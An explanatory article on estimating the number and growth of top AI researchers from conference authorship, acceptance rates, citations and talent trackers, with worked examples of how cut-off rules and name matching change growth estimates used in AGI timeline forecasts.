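# Counting top AI researchers: conference authorship, citations and talent trackers as measures of research effort

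## What a count of top AI researchers is for

A count of top AI researchers is an estimate, usually year by year, of how many people do high-quality research in artificial intelligence. Analysts build these counts from public records: author lists from the field's main conferences, the much shorter lists of papers that conferences pick for talks, rankings of highly cited scientists, and "talent trackers" that record where researchers studied and where they now work. Think tanks mostly use the counts to compare countries. Forecasters use them to estimate how fast research effort has grown, because some forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, measure time in research effort instead of calendar years.

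Such a forecast starts from an effort-based prior, a probability for when AGI arrives that depends on how much research people have already done without producing it. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats every 1% rise in the total research done so far as one more chance of success. The result therefore depends mainly on the growth rate of accumulated effort and hardly at all on the absolute amount. Davidson wanted to estimate that rate from the growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality", but could not find that figure. The available sources gave the number of researchers at one moment, or the rise in conference attendance, or the rise in published papers, and they implied growth of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. Davidson settled on about 11%, the average growth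 in peer-reviewed AI papers over the previous 20 years. With Davidson's central settings for everything else, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, is 3.2% if growth is 3% a year and 11% if growth is 21% a year.

### How a conference chooses its papers

Much of the evidence comes from three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS dates from 1987. ICLR is the youngest. According to Wikiwand's *International Conference on Learning Representations*, neural network pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio founded it in 2012, and it has used open peer review since its first meeting in 2013. The three conferences overlap heavily in subject, and many researchers publish at all of them.

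NeurIPS is an example of how conferences select papers. Its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a May 6 deadline for full papers and a September 24 date for decisions. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) limits the main text to nine pages and requires papers to be anonymous. Authors enter their names in the submission form by a deadline two days before the paper is due. After that, they can reorder the list but cannot add or remove anyone. AI agents and language models cannot be listed as authors, however much of the work they did, so a count of authors includes only humans.

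Reviewers then grade the paper from 1 to 4 on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, and score it overall from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers and their reviewers, writes a first summary. The authors reply, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the reply, and the area chair decides with a more senior colleague whether to accept the paper. The scores guide the decision but don't determine it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that area chairs got some papers accepted despite disagreement among reviewers, and got others rejected despite high ratings because the chairs had found flaws the reviewers missed.

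Main-track authors are people with a paper accepted to the main track, the conference's principal programme. NeurIPS also has tracks for datasets and evaluations and for position papers, each with its own criteria, so anyone counting "NeurIPS authors" has to say which tracks the count includes.

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML accept roughly a quarter of submissions. The NeurIPS chairs reported 5,290 acceptances in 2025. ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026) gave similar figures for their latest meetings, ICLR in a retrospective on its review process and ICML in its fact sheet.

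| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted | Orals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | 77 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | 223 |
| ICML 2026, main track | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | 168 |

These rates make acceptance look harder than it is for most finished papers. At ICLR, authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after reading discouraging reviews, and the conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 that remained. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that space played a negligible role in the 2025 decisions and that the acceptance rate was on par with earlier years. At a steady rate, the number of accepted papers rises in proportion to submissions, which at NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. It is harder to know whether the standard stayed the same. The chairs were optimistic that it had, but they also described a noisier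 process, with less experienced reviewers and more papers on topics that few reviewers knew well.

The last column of the table shows a second, much tighter selection among accepted papers. Most are presented as posters, with an author standing beside a printed summary in a large hall and talking to whoever stops. A few are orals, which an author presents as a talk to an audience. There is often a tier of spotlights between the two. In an email to authors, reproduced in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025), ICML described its 313 "spotlight posters" as the submissions its program committee recommended most highly, the top 2.6% of all it received. For NeurIPS 2025, a user of the same forum, root (2025), listed 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, which add up to the official total.

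Sources often differ slightly on these counts. Paper Copilot's independent tally, *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, also lists 77 orals but only 683 spotlights. The conference's own fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 87 orals, probably because it covers three tracks.

The oral figures for the other two conferences also come from outside tallies, papers.cool's *ICML.2026* and Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* (2026). Orals made up about 1.5% of accepted papers at NeurIPS, 2.6% at ICML and 4.2% at ICLR, so an oral is a different level of distinction at each conference. The tiers also change from year to year. ICLR had 380 spotlights in 2025 and none in 2026. At ICML, every accepted paper got a talk in 2022, 118 of them long and 1,117 short, but only 144 of 2,610 did in 2024.

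In machine learning the conference paper is the complete, permanent publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. This is partly because of speed. NeurIPS authors get an answer on a known date, 20 weeks after the deadline, while journals take papers on a rolling schedule and promise no such date. Conferences also offer an audience. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) announces room at the conference for 88 papers from three journals, compared with five thousand or more in the main track, and lists greater visibility as one of the purposes. Publishing at conferences makes researchers easier to count, because much of the field's published work appears in dated annual batches with names attached.

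### Citations, headcount and researcher-years

A citation is a reference to a paper in the bibliography of a later one. Citations are spread very unequally. *Faster R-CNN*, a 2015 NeurIPS paper on finding objects in images, had more than 56,700 by the time NeurIPS gave it an award for lasting influence in 2025, and most papers get far fewer. Citations are attractive as a test of quality because they reflect what other researchers went on to use, whereas acceptance reflects what a few referees thought in advance. But citations take time to accumulate, and even a brilliant paper from last month has none yet. A fair comparison between years therefore has to count every paper's citations over the same number of years after publication, known as a citation window.

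Headcount is the number of people doing AI research in a given year, each counted once whatever their output. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so headcount has to be estimated from stand-ins such as conference attendance, which can mislead badly. Attendance at NeurIPS fell by a third between 2020 and 2022, from 22,823 to 15,390, but the 2020 meeting was online and the 2022 meeting was in New Orleans, so the drop doesn't show that a third of researchers left the field. Over the nine years to 2019, attendance grew by about 29% a year, far faster than the 11% a year that Davidson took from published papers.

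A researcher-year, the unit of accumulated effort, is one person doing research for one year. If a field has accumulated 4,000 researcher-years and 1,000 people work in it this year, its total grows by 25%. When headcount grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so a forecaster can work from the growth of an annual count. When headcount growth suddenly speeds up, growth in the total takes some years to catch up.

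### Why some researchers might count for more

Measuring effort in researcher-years gives a first-year student the same weight as the inventor of a widely used method. The history of science gives reason to doubt that their contributions are equal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found, in records of chemistry and physics papers, that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one, so about 60% of authors had published only once. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in the 1960s that if a field had *N* authors, about √*N* of them produced half of its papers.

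If contributions to progress are anywhere near as lopsided, most of the people in a headcount add little to the quantity a forecaster cares about. Some analysts therefore leave most researchers out. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks where AI researchers come from and where they go, covers only NeurIPS authors in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). It treats them as roughly the top 20% of the field and focuses on them because it thinks they are the people able to open up important new areas. But MacroPolo wanted to compare countries in a single year, and a sample chosen for that may not be suitable for measuring growth.

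All the options fit one formula. Write *E*(*t*) for effort in year *t*, and give each researcher *i* active in that year a weight *w*:

*E*(*t*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*t*)

The sum is a headcount if every researcher has a weight of 1. It is an elite count if researchers who pass some test of quality have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0. It is a citation-weighted total if each researcher's weight is the number of citations that their papers from that year collect. Elite counts and citation-weighted totals, when followed from year to year, are both elite series.

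The choice can change the growth rate completely, as an invented field of five people shows. Four of them are active in the first year and E joins in the second. The figures are citations to each year's papers, over equal windows, and the elite test is 100 citations or more. (The test could instead take a set share of the field or a set number of people, which would change the elite row.)

| Researcher | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
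|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 560 | |
| B | 120 | 120 | |
| C | 50 | 40 | |
| D | 30 | 20 | |
| E | not active | 10 | |
| **Headcount** | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| **Elite count** | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| **Citation-weighted total** | 500 | 750 | 50% |

The three answers differ because any weighted sum equals the headcount multiplied by the average weight. Headcount grows by a factor of 1.25. The elite share of the field falls from a half to two fifths, a factor of 0.8, so the number of elite researchers doesn't grow (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Average citations per person rise from 125 to 150, a factor of 1.2, so total citations grow by 50% (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5).

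The unequal output that Lotka and Price described does not by itself make headcount a bad measure of growth. If output were distributed the same way every year, the average weight per researcher would stay constant, and the headcount and the weighted total would grow at the same rate. Weighting is useful here only if the mix of researchers changes. In a fast-growing field, the average weight could well fall because many beginners join. The NeurIPS chairs reported an unusually large number of first-time area chairs in 2025, which is consistent with this but only weak evidence for it. The average could also rise, if money and prestige attract stronger researchers than before.

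Each set of weights has its own problems. Citation weights count A's second year as 56 times E's, so the result depends almost entirely on A. If A's citations had stayed at 300, the total would have fallen by 2%. Citations also measure research output, while the prior is about research input. And citations per paper can rise without any change in researchers' ability, because a growing field produces more papers that cite earlier work. The elite count is steadier, but it gives A and B the same weight and gives C, D and E none.

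A plain headcount avoids these problems but creates one of consistency. Davidson judges whether AI research has grown unusually fast by comparing its growth with 4.3% a year, the average growth rate from 1930 to 2014 of what the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues call the effective number of researchers in the United States. Bloom and colleagues calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so better-paid researchers count for more. A headcount of AI researchers weights everyone equally, so its growth is not quite comparable with the 4.3% figure.

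## Choosing the cut-off: a share, a number or a standard

The elite test in the five-person field was a fixed level of achievement, 100 citations. An analyst could just as well have counted the top half of the field, or the top two people. All three tests pick A and B in the first year, but they give different results once the field grows. The choice of test largely determines the growth rate of the elite before anyone has collected data.

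### Three rules and their growth rates

A fixed-share cut-off counts a set percentage of researchers as elite, so the elite grows at the same rate as the total headcount. If headcount grows by 25% a year, so does the elite, whether the share is 20% or 0.1%. This is fine for comparing countries in one year, but it adds nothing to the headcount as a measure of growth. A group labelled the top 20% may also stop being 20% of the field. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% in both 2019 and 2022, although accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 2,671 in between. The 20% figure can be right for both years only if the whole field grew about as fast as the conference.

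A fixed-number cut-off shows zero growth in the number of top researchers, because a list of the 100 most cited has 100 names however large the field becomes. Accumulated effort still rises by 100 researcher-years each year, but its annual growth rate falls to 10% after ten years and 5% after twenty. Getting onto the list also becomes harder. If the field becomes 3.8 times as large and the newcomers are as good as the people already there, the person who used to rank 100th now ranks about 380th.

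A fixed-standard cut-off counts every researcher who meets an unchanging standard. The size of the elite is then *N* × *p*, where *p* is the chance that a researcher meets the standard. If newcomers resemble incumbents, *p* stays constant and the elite grows by 25% a year, as it does under a fixed share. The elite grows more slowly than the field only if newcomers are weaker on average or the standard rises.

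### Weaker newcomers and rising bars

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 2% meet the standard. Headcount grows by 25% a year for six years, nobody leaves, and only 1% of the newcomers meet it.

| Year | Headcount | Elite | Growth of elite over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | |
| 1 | 12,500 | 225 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 15,625 | 256 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 19,531 | 295 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 24,414 | 344 | 16.5% |
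| 5 | 30,518 | 405 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 38,147 | 481 | 18.8% |

The 28,147 newcomers add about 281 people to the original elite of 200. Over the six years, the elite grows by an average of 15.8% a year, well below 25%.

However, the last column rises every year. As newcomers come to make up nearly all of the field, the share who meet the standard settles at 1% and the elite again grows by 25% a year. A single drop in the quality of newcomers therefore slows the elite's growth only temporarily. Growth would stay at 15.8% only if the share fell by 7.4% every year, from 2% to about 0.9% after ten years, and that would require each intake to be weaker than the one before.

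Sociologists of science had assumed that the pace of discovery depends on how many talented people enter science. *Little science, big science revisited* recounts Price's argument that the number of high-quality scientists rises more slowly than the total number of scientists. Under Price's square-root rule, which is one version of this claim, √*N* people write half the papers. In the example, that group would grow from 100 to 195, or 11.8% a year.

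Newcomers can also look weaker than they are. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that abler authors have longer publishing careers, so young researchers are less able on average than older ones. Suppose 10 people in every intake of 1,000 can clear the bar, and 500 of the other 990 leave within a few years. Then 2% of the survivors clear the bar, compared with 1% of new arrivals, as in the table, even though every intake is equally good. If such a field grows at a steady rate, its mix of young and old stays the same and the elite grows as fast as headcount. The elite grows more slowly than headcount only while growth is speeding up, because the field is then getting younger. A fair test compares intakes at the same career stage.

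A rising bar has the same effect on the count as weaker newcomers. For example, the number of researchers above any level of ability might vary inversely with the square of that level, which is roughly the pattern Lotka found for papers but with a thinner tail. If reviewers demanded 5% more each year, the elite would then grow 13.4% a year (1.25/1.05²) instead of 25%, even with no change in who is joining. The bar can also fall, as a threshold of 100 citations does when a growing field cites more. An elite series alone therefore can't show whether the people or the bar changed.

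### Totals that give everyone some weight

A weighted total has no cut-off, but its growth depends on the shape of the distribution. The usual model for very unequal output is the Pareto distribution. If the least productive researcher has an output of 1, the fraction of researchers with an output above *x* is 1/*x*^α. The lower the tail exponent, α, the more unequal the output and the more the total depends on a few people.

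When α is above 1, average output is finite and equals α/(α − 1). Total output is then roughly *N* times that average, so it grows with headcount. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. As the field grows, it tends to include people with more extreme output, who keep raising the observed average.

The size of that effect can be worked out from the top researcher's output. In a field of *N* researchers, the expected number with an output above *x* is *N*/*x*^α. This equals 1 when *x* = *N*^(1/α), so the top researcher's output is typically around that level. When α is below 1, the top few researchers produce much of the total output, and the total grows at the same rate as the top researcher's output. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers quadruples the total.

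| Tail exponent α | Total grows in proportion to | Growth a year if headcount grows 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *N* | 25% |
| 1 | *N* × ln *N* | about 28% |
| 0.8 | *N*^1.25 | 32% |
| 0.5 | *N*² | 56% |

Newcomers are no better than incumbents in any of these rows. The extra growth comes entirely from drawing more people from a distribution with a very long tail. By contrast, the number of people above a fixed bar *x* is *N*/*x*^α, which grows in proportion to *N* for any α.

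Lotka's inverse-square law puts papers on the boundary, at an exponent of about 1. But one person can write only so many papers, so the real tail must end somewhere, and other data suggest a milder shape. In the 1950s the Nobel-winning physicist William Shockley studied publications and patents at research laboratories including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on whether science depends on a few great people, he found a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. That distribution is very unequal but has a finite average, so the total should again grow roughly with headcount. For most practical purposes 25% is the better guess, though if α is only slightly above 1, one star can still change a year's total noticeably, as A did in the five-person field.

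### How each rule fits a view of discovery

A fixed share makes sense if the number of people who can do important work grows with the field. This might happen because each new subfield needs its own leaders, so a field with four times as many topics has room for four times as many leaders. In that case, being in the top fifth matters more than reaching any absolute level.

A fixed number of top researchers is a suitable cut-off for a field with a limited number of openings. If a hundred teams are pursuing the same result, another hundred may change who finds it first without making it come much sooner. Similarly, if only 100 people at a time can direct experiments on the largest computing clusters, a rise in headcount increases competition for those places without adding any. The competition might still raise the quality of the people who fill them, and a count fixed at 100 wouldn't reflect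 that.

A fixed standard implies that some discoveries require a certain level of ability, and that people above that level add to progress independently of each other. Of the three rules, it is the only one under which data on researchers can change the growth rate. It also implies that someone just below the bar contributes nothing. A weighted total avoids this sharp cut-off, but it treats enough weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one, so that ten people with 50 citations each would equal one person with 500.

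There is good evidence that a small group does much of the most influential work. Nintil cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, which found that 15 million scientists published between 1996 and 2011 but only 1% published every year. That 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Co-authorship probably exaggerates the group's contribution, since people who run large laboratories put their names on many papers. The finding fits all three rules, because the group is a share (1%), a number (about 150,000) and a set of people who met a standard (a paper every year). To choose between the rules, one would need to know how the group changes when science doubles in size.

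### Evidence that average ability falls

The most direct evidence comes from *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024), which studies the whole US research workforce. It estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, while their number rose about sixfold. These figures imply that total research ability only tripled, growing by about 2% a year while headcount grew by about 3.2%.

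Ekerdt and Wu define researchers as scientists and engineers whose main work is research or development. They took the share of such people in each occupation from a national survey of college graduates and applied it to census data going back to 1960. Their model assumes that people decide whether to go to college and whether to go into research by weighing pay against costs and preferences. In this model, researchers' average ability falls only if the marginal researcher, who only just chooses research, is less able than the average researcher.

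Nobody observes ability directly, so the estimate relies on earnings. The spread of earnings widened among both researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if expanding colleges admitted people further down the ability range. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research are somewhat less able than average.

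Nearly all of the estimated decline in average ability comes from college expansion, which raised graduates from about 10% of the workforce to 37%. The share of graduates who went into research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%, which made research more selective among graduates and slightly raised average ability. The decline reflects a change in who does research and doesn't mean that any individual got worse. In the model, it stops when research stops growing as a share of the workforce.

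Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in an updated appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Both estimates work out at about 1.2% a year when compounded. (The 2024 paper gives 0.86%, which is the total fall divided by the number of years.)

The weak point is the assumption that the whole rise in earnings inequality reflects a wider range of ability. If firms began to pay their best researchers more, the model would wrongly imply that recruits had become weaker. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the assumption and offer some checks. Earnings inequality also rose among researchers under 35, so an ageing workforce doesn't explain the rise. Scientists and engineers in a cohort first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a US military aptitude test than those in a 1979 cohort. Other workers' scores showed no such change.

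Patents provide similar but less clear evidence. Ekerdt and Wu counted the citations patents received over ten years, using only patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. But the adjustment compares new inventors with more experienced ones, and Ekerdt and Wu caution that inexperience could account for part of the gap.

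Education data support the mechanism. Denmark's government made its universities expand their doctoral programmes, and the annual intake doubled from about 1,200 in 2002 to 2,400 in 2012. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) uses scores from the Danish military's IQ test and finds that about 0.5% of men with a median score enrol in a PhD at some point, compared with 6–7% of those in the top percentile. Ekerdt and Wu report that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially with the expansion. British universities grew even more, from 5% of people aged 17 to 30 in 1960 to 43% by 2007. RFBerlin's *Should we keep expanding the number of university graduates?* concludes that this expansion drew in progressively less talented students.

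*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been increasing, which counts against the view that research has become much less productive. Ability could still have fallen, because better tools could have made up for weaker staff, and the amount of discovery in a patent can vary. But an estimate based mostly on wages would be more convincing if output had fallen too.

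If the decline in average researcher ability is real, it also affects Davidson's 4.3% benchmark, which Bloom and colleagues derived from research spending divided by skilled wages. Ekerdt and Wu point out that weaker researchers lower both the spending and the average wage, so ability cancels out and the result is effectively a headcount. Subtracting 1.2% a year for the decline would leave a benchmark of about 3%. A forecaster who corrects the AI series for falling quality should also correct the benchmark.

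### Whether the estimate applies to AI

The American figure is not much help in estimating the growth of total ability in AI, because the result depends on how it is applied. If average ability in AI falls with headcount as it did in the United States, 25% growth in headcount becomes about 15% growth in total ability. But in Ekerdt and Wu's model, ability depends on research's share of the workforce, which rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%. Using that relationship, 25% growth in AI's share of the workforce becomes about 5% growth in total ability. Both estimates also rest on a college expansion that AI did not need in order to grow.

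AI research is a small field compared with the US research workforce of two million or more. It can grow for years by hiring physicists, mathematicians and programmers who already have their degrees, and the earnings data suggest that this lowers the quality of researchers only slightly. Graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than those who stayed in other jobs. Once in research, they earned only about 6% less than existing researchers. If newcomers to AI were 6% less able than existing researchers, total ability in the six-year example would grow by about 24% a year instead of 25%.

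An elite count is more sensitive than a total to differences in average ability, because a small difference in the average can greatly change the share of researchers above a high bar. Suppose ability is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in its logarithm, close to the spread of American researchers' earnings. If 2% of incumbents clear the bar and newcomers are 6% less able on average, about 1.6% of newcomers clear it, and the elite grows by about 21% a year. If newcomers are about 15% less able, only 1% clear it, half the incumbents' rate, as in the table.

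Recruiting from abroad should also limit the fall in researchers' ability. Immigrants rose from 6% to 18% of the American workforce between 1970 and 2021. When Ekerdt and Wu attributed every difference in pay and career choice between immigrants and other workers to ability, their estimate of the fall over those years shrank from 37.6% to 31.7%. They consider this an extreme case, because it implies that the average immigrant is 85% more able than the average American-born worker.

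Talent isn't close to running out either. In the Danish data, about 90% of men with top-percentile IQ scores and fathers in the richest 5% never started a PhD. Higher pay and prestige could draw more such people into AI, and newcomers might then be stronger than incumbents. The Danish expansion is a reason not to count on this, because average quality fell there even though plenty of able people remained outside. AI has grown both by hiring experienced people and by training many more students, and the evidence of falling quality is strongest for students. Elite growth in AI is therefore more likely to be somewhat slower than headcount growth, but we can't use the American estimate to measure the gap.

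## Counting the authors of accepted papers

To count people each year from the conferences' author lists, an analyst has to choose which papers to include, work out which names belong to the same person, and decide how much credit each author gets. A careless choice at any of these steps can change the count's growth rate by several percentage points.

### From names to people

Counts have to cover the same venues and tracks every year. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports about 4,500 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024, whereas main-track counts give 4,035. Papers from the datasets track probably make up most of the gap. Comparing 4,500 for 2024 with the main-track figure of 5,290 for 2025 would give growth of 18% instead of 31%. The 88 journal papers at NeurIPS 2026 raise a similar problem, since their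 authors will present them at the conference although they did not go through its review.

Author lists come from the published proceedings or from OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews. OpenReview holds more information, but a rejected NeurIPS paper becomes public there only if its authors agree. Paper Copilot therefore lists just 5,526 submissions for NeurIPS 2025 and shows 95% of them as accepted, although the true acceptance rate was 24.5%. ICLR makes all its rejected papers public, so an analyst can count everyone who submitted a paper, including those who were rejected.

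Matching names to people is harder. An analyst who treats two people with the same name as one will get a count that is too low. One of the papers that won an award at NeurIPS 2025 has two authors called Yang Yue, and one of the 88 journal papers has two called Hao Wang. An analyst can also overcount by treating two versions of one name as two people, since some versions omit accents or shorten first names to initials. Sorbonne University's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019), a notice about a professor's success at the conference, has "M. Cord" in the headline and "Matthieu Cord" in the text.

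A workable method is to group names that match after ignoring accents, capitalization and punctuation. Within each group, the analyst treats entries as one person if they share a co-author, institution or narrow topic. The analyst can then estimate the error rate by checking a few hundred names by hand.

OpenReview profiles make authors easier to count. NeurIPS requires every author to have one, and each profile name ends in a number, as in Po-Yi_Lu1, which separates people who share a name. But one person can have two profiles. When NeurIPS (2019) published statistics on that year's submissions, its programme chairs had to merge duplicate profiles before they could count the people. Identifying people by profile in recent years and by name in earlier ones also creates a break in the series.

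As a field grows, a count based on names alone misses a larger share of its researchers because more of them share names. This always makes measured growth slightly too low. Suppose any two researchers have the same small chance *q* of sharing a name. A field of *N* researchers then has about *qN*²/2 pairs with the same name, so the count misses a fraction of roughly *qN*/2. If it misses 2% of 5,000 authors, it misses about 8% of 20,000. If the field took six years to grow that much, its true growth rate would be 26% a year and the measured rate just under 25%.

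### Authorships, people and credit

Five of the journal papers that NeurIPS listed for 2026 show how the possible counts differ.

| Paper | Authors | |
|---|---|---|
| *FedIndex* | 4 | two called Hao Wang |
| *FusionProt* | 3 | one is Kira Radinsky |
| *Neural Fourier Transform for Multiple Time Series Prediction* | 3 | one is Kira Radinsky |
| *Statistical field theory for Markov decision processes under uncertainty* | 1 | George Stamatescu |
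| *DINOv3* | 26 | |

The papers have 37 authorships, meaning places on an author list, but only 36 authors, because Radinsky appears twice. Matching by name alone would give 35, because it would merge the two Hao Wangs. Five people are first authors. On a paper with *n* authors, fractional counting gives each one 1/*n* of the credit, so Stamatescu gets 1, Radinsky gets 2/3 and each *DINOv3* author gets 1/26. The credits add up to 5.

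The number of people depends on three quantities:

people = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per person

In this example, the number of people is 5 × 7.4 ÷ 1.03 = 36. Adding *DINOv3* raises the number of papers from four to five (25%) and the number of people from ten to 36 (260%).

Total fractional credit always equals the number of papers, so it adds nothing to a paper count as a measure of growth. Fractional credit is more useful for dividing credit between countries or setting a minimum for inclusion. A minimum of a quarter of a paper would keep the other ten people and exclude everyone who worked on *DINOv3*. However, the same minimum gets harder to meet as teams grow, because each author gets less credit per paper.

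The number of first authors is also close to the number of papers, and is lower only when someone is first author on more than one. In most machine learning papers, the first author did the largest share of the work and is often a student, so this count leaves out many senior researchers. Theorists often list authors alphabetically instead. For example, one of the runners-up for the NeurIPS 2025 awards, a paper on online learning, is by Chase, Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, and Chase probably comes first because of the alphabet rather than the share of work.

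The number of different people is the natural choice for an elite series, since the aim is to measure researchers. The paper count is a good check because it doesn't depend on matching names.

### Growth at the three conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts accepted main-track papers at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. The table combines its figures with official totals where these exist. NeurIPS submission counts for 2020 to 2024 come from Paper Copilot.

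| Year | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS accepted | ICML accepted | ICLR accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 767 | 502 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,898 | 1,080 | 687 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 1,178 | 859 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 1,231 | 1,094 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 1,865 | 1,573 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 2,638 | 2,260 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 3,402 | 3,703 |
| 2026 | | | 6,552 | 5,355 |
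| **Growth a year, 2019–2025** | 22% | 24% | 28% | 40% |

Accepted papers at NeurIPS grew by 24% a year, slightly faster in the second half of the period than in the first. Submissions grew by 22% a year. The difference comes from the acceptance rate, which rose from 21.6% to 24.5%. Most of the difference dates from 2021, when submissions fell by 4% but accepted papers rose by 23%, because the conference accepted 26% of papers, up from 20% the year before. Someone counting only accepted authors would have seen a sharp increase that year.

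Compilers' totals for accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 range from 5,275 to 5,290, but this gap hardly affects growth over six years. The stage at which submissions are counted matters much more. *Impressions from NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver* (Coadou, 2020) reports that 9,185 papers were submitted in 2019, 6,743 remained after "filtering", and 6,614 remained when authors heard the decisions. Growth from 9,185 to the 21,575 valid submissions of 2025 would be only 15% a year.

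The growth rate also depends on which conferences are counted. The number of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together grew by 29% a year from 2019 to 2025. Adding the other two conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban cover, ACL for language processing and CVPR for computer vision, lowers this to 24%, partly because CVPR grew by only 14%. Measured from 2017 instead of 2019, the rate for all five is 30%. ICLR's 40% probably overstates the growth of the field, because ICLR was still young in 2019 and some of its new authors would already have been publishing elsewhere. The NeurIPS rate could understate the field's growth if some NeurIPS authors moved to ICLR.

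A longer series isn't necessarily better, because one that runs from the 1990s to the present measures the size of the programme at first and the number of submissions later. According to Paper Copilot, NeurIPS accepted between 140 and 158 papers every year from 1993 to 2000. It accepted exactly 207 in 2002, 2004 and 2005, although submissions rose from 710 in 2002 to 822 in 2005. In effect it was accepting a fixed number, presumably because it had room for only so many papers. Since 2013 it has accepted 20% to 26% of submissions, which is closer to a fixed share.

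The 2026 figures show how unreliable a single year can be. Accepted papers rose by 45% at ICLR and nearly doubled at ICML, which raised ICML's average annual growth since 2019 from 28% to 36%. In *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, a Chinese report from the conference, 陈 (2026) writes that ICML's submissions doubled in a year and that its reviewing standards went through a "recalibration". (The report gives 6,352 accepted papers, exactly 200 fewer than ICML's fact sheet, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) The number of good researchers is unlikely to have doubled in twelve months, so something else must have contributed, such as more papers per person. As of early December, there seemed to be no public total for the main track of NeurIPS 2026.

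### Why a 25% acceptance rate doesn't select the top 25% of researchers

MacroPolo bases its top-20% label for NeurIPS authors on the conference's low acceptance rates, 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But those rates apply to papers, and a person who submits several needs only one acceptance to be counted. If each paper has a 24.5% chance and the outcomes are independent, someone who submits *n* papers has at least one accepted with probability 1 − 0.755ⁿ.

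| Papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 94% |

The same calculation applies to someone who submits one paper a year for five years, so counting everyone with a paper in the last five years is much less selective than counting for one year. It also applies to papers resubmitted to other conferences. At the latest acceptance rates, a paper submitted to NeurIPS, then ICLR, then ICML until one accepts it has about a 60% chance of getting in. This estimate is too high for most rejected papers, which are weaker on average than new ones, but a researcher who keeps resubmitting still has a much better chance of acceptance than at any one conference.

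Some researchers are more likely than others to have a paper accepted. In 2019 about 30% of the people who submitted papers to NeurIPS were neither on its list of invited reviewers and chairs nor co-authors of anyone who was. NeurIPS reported that this group's papers made up close to 30% of submissions and that only about one in ten was accepted, which implies an acceptance rate of about 27% for all other papers. Senior area chairs, the most senior people in the reviewing process below the programme chairs, submitted 5.24 papers each on average, with an acceptance rate of 35%. At those averages, a senior area chair had about a 90% chance of having at least one paper accepted, compared with about 10% for an outsider who submitted a single paper.

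Much of that gap may reflect real differences in skill and experience. But the conference judges each paper as a whole, and an acceptance counts for everyone on the author list. A beginner who joins five of a strong group's papers has nearly the same chance of an acceptance as the person who runs the group, while an equally able beginner working alone will probably not get one.

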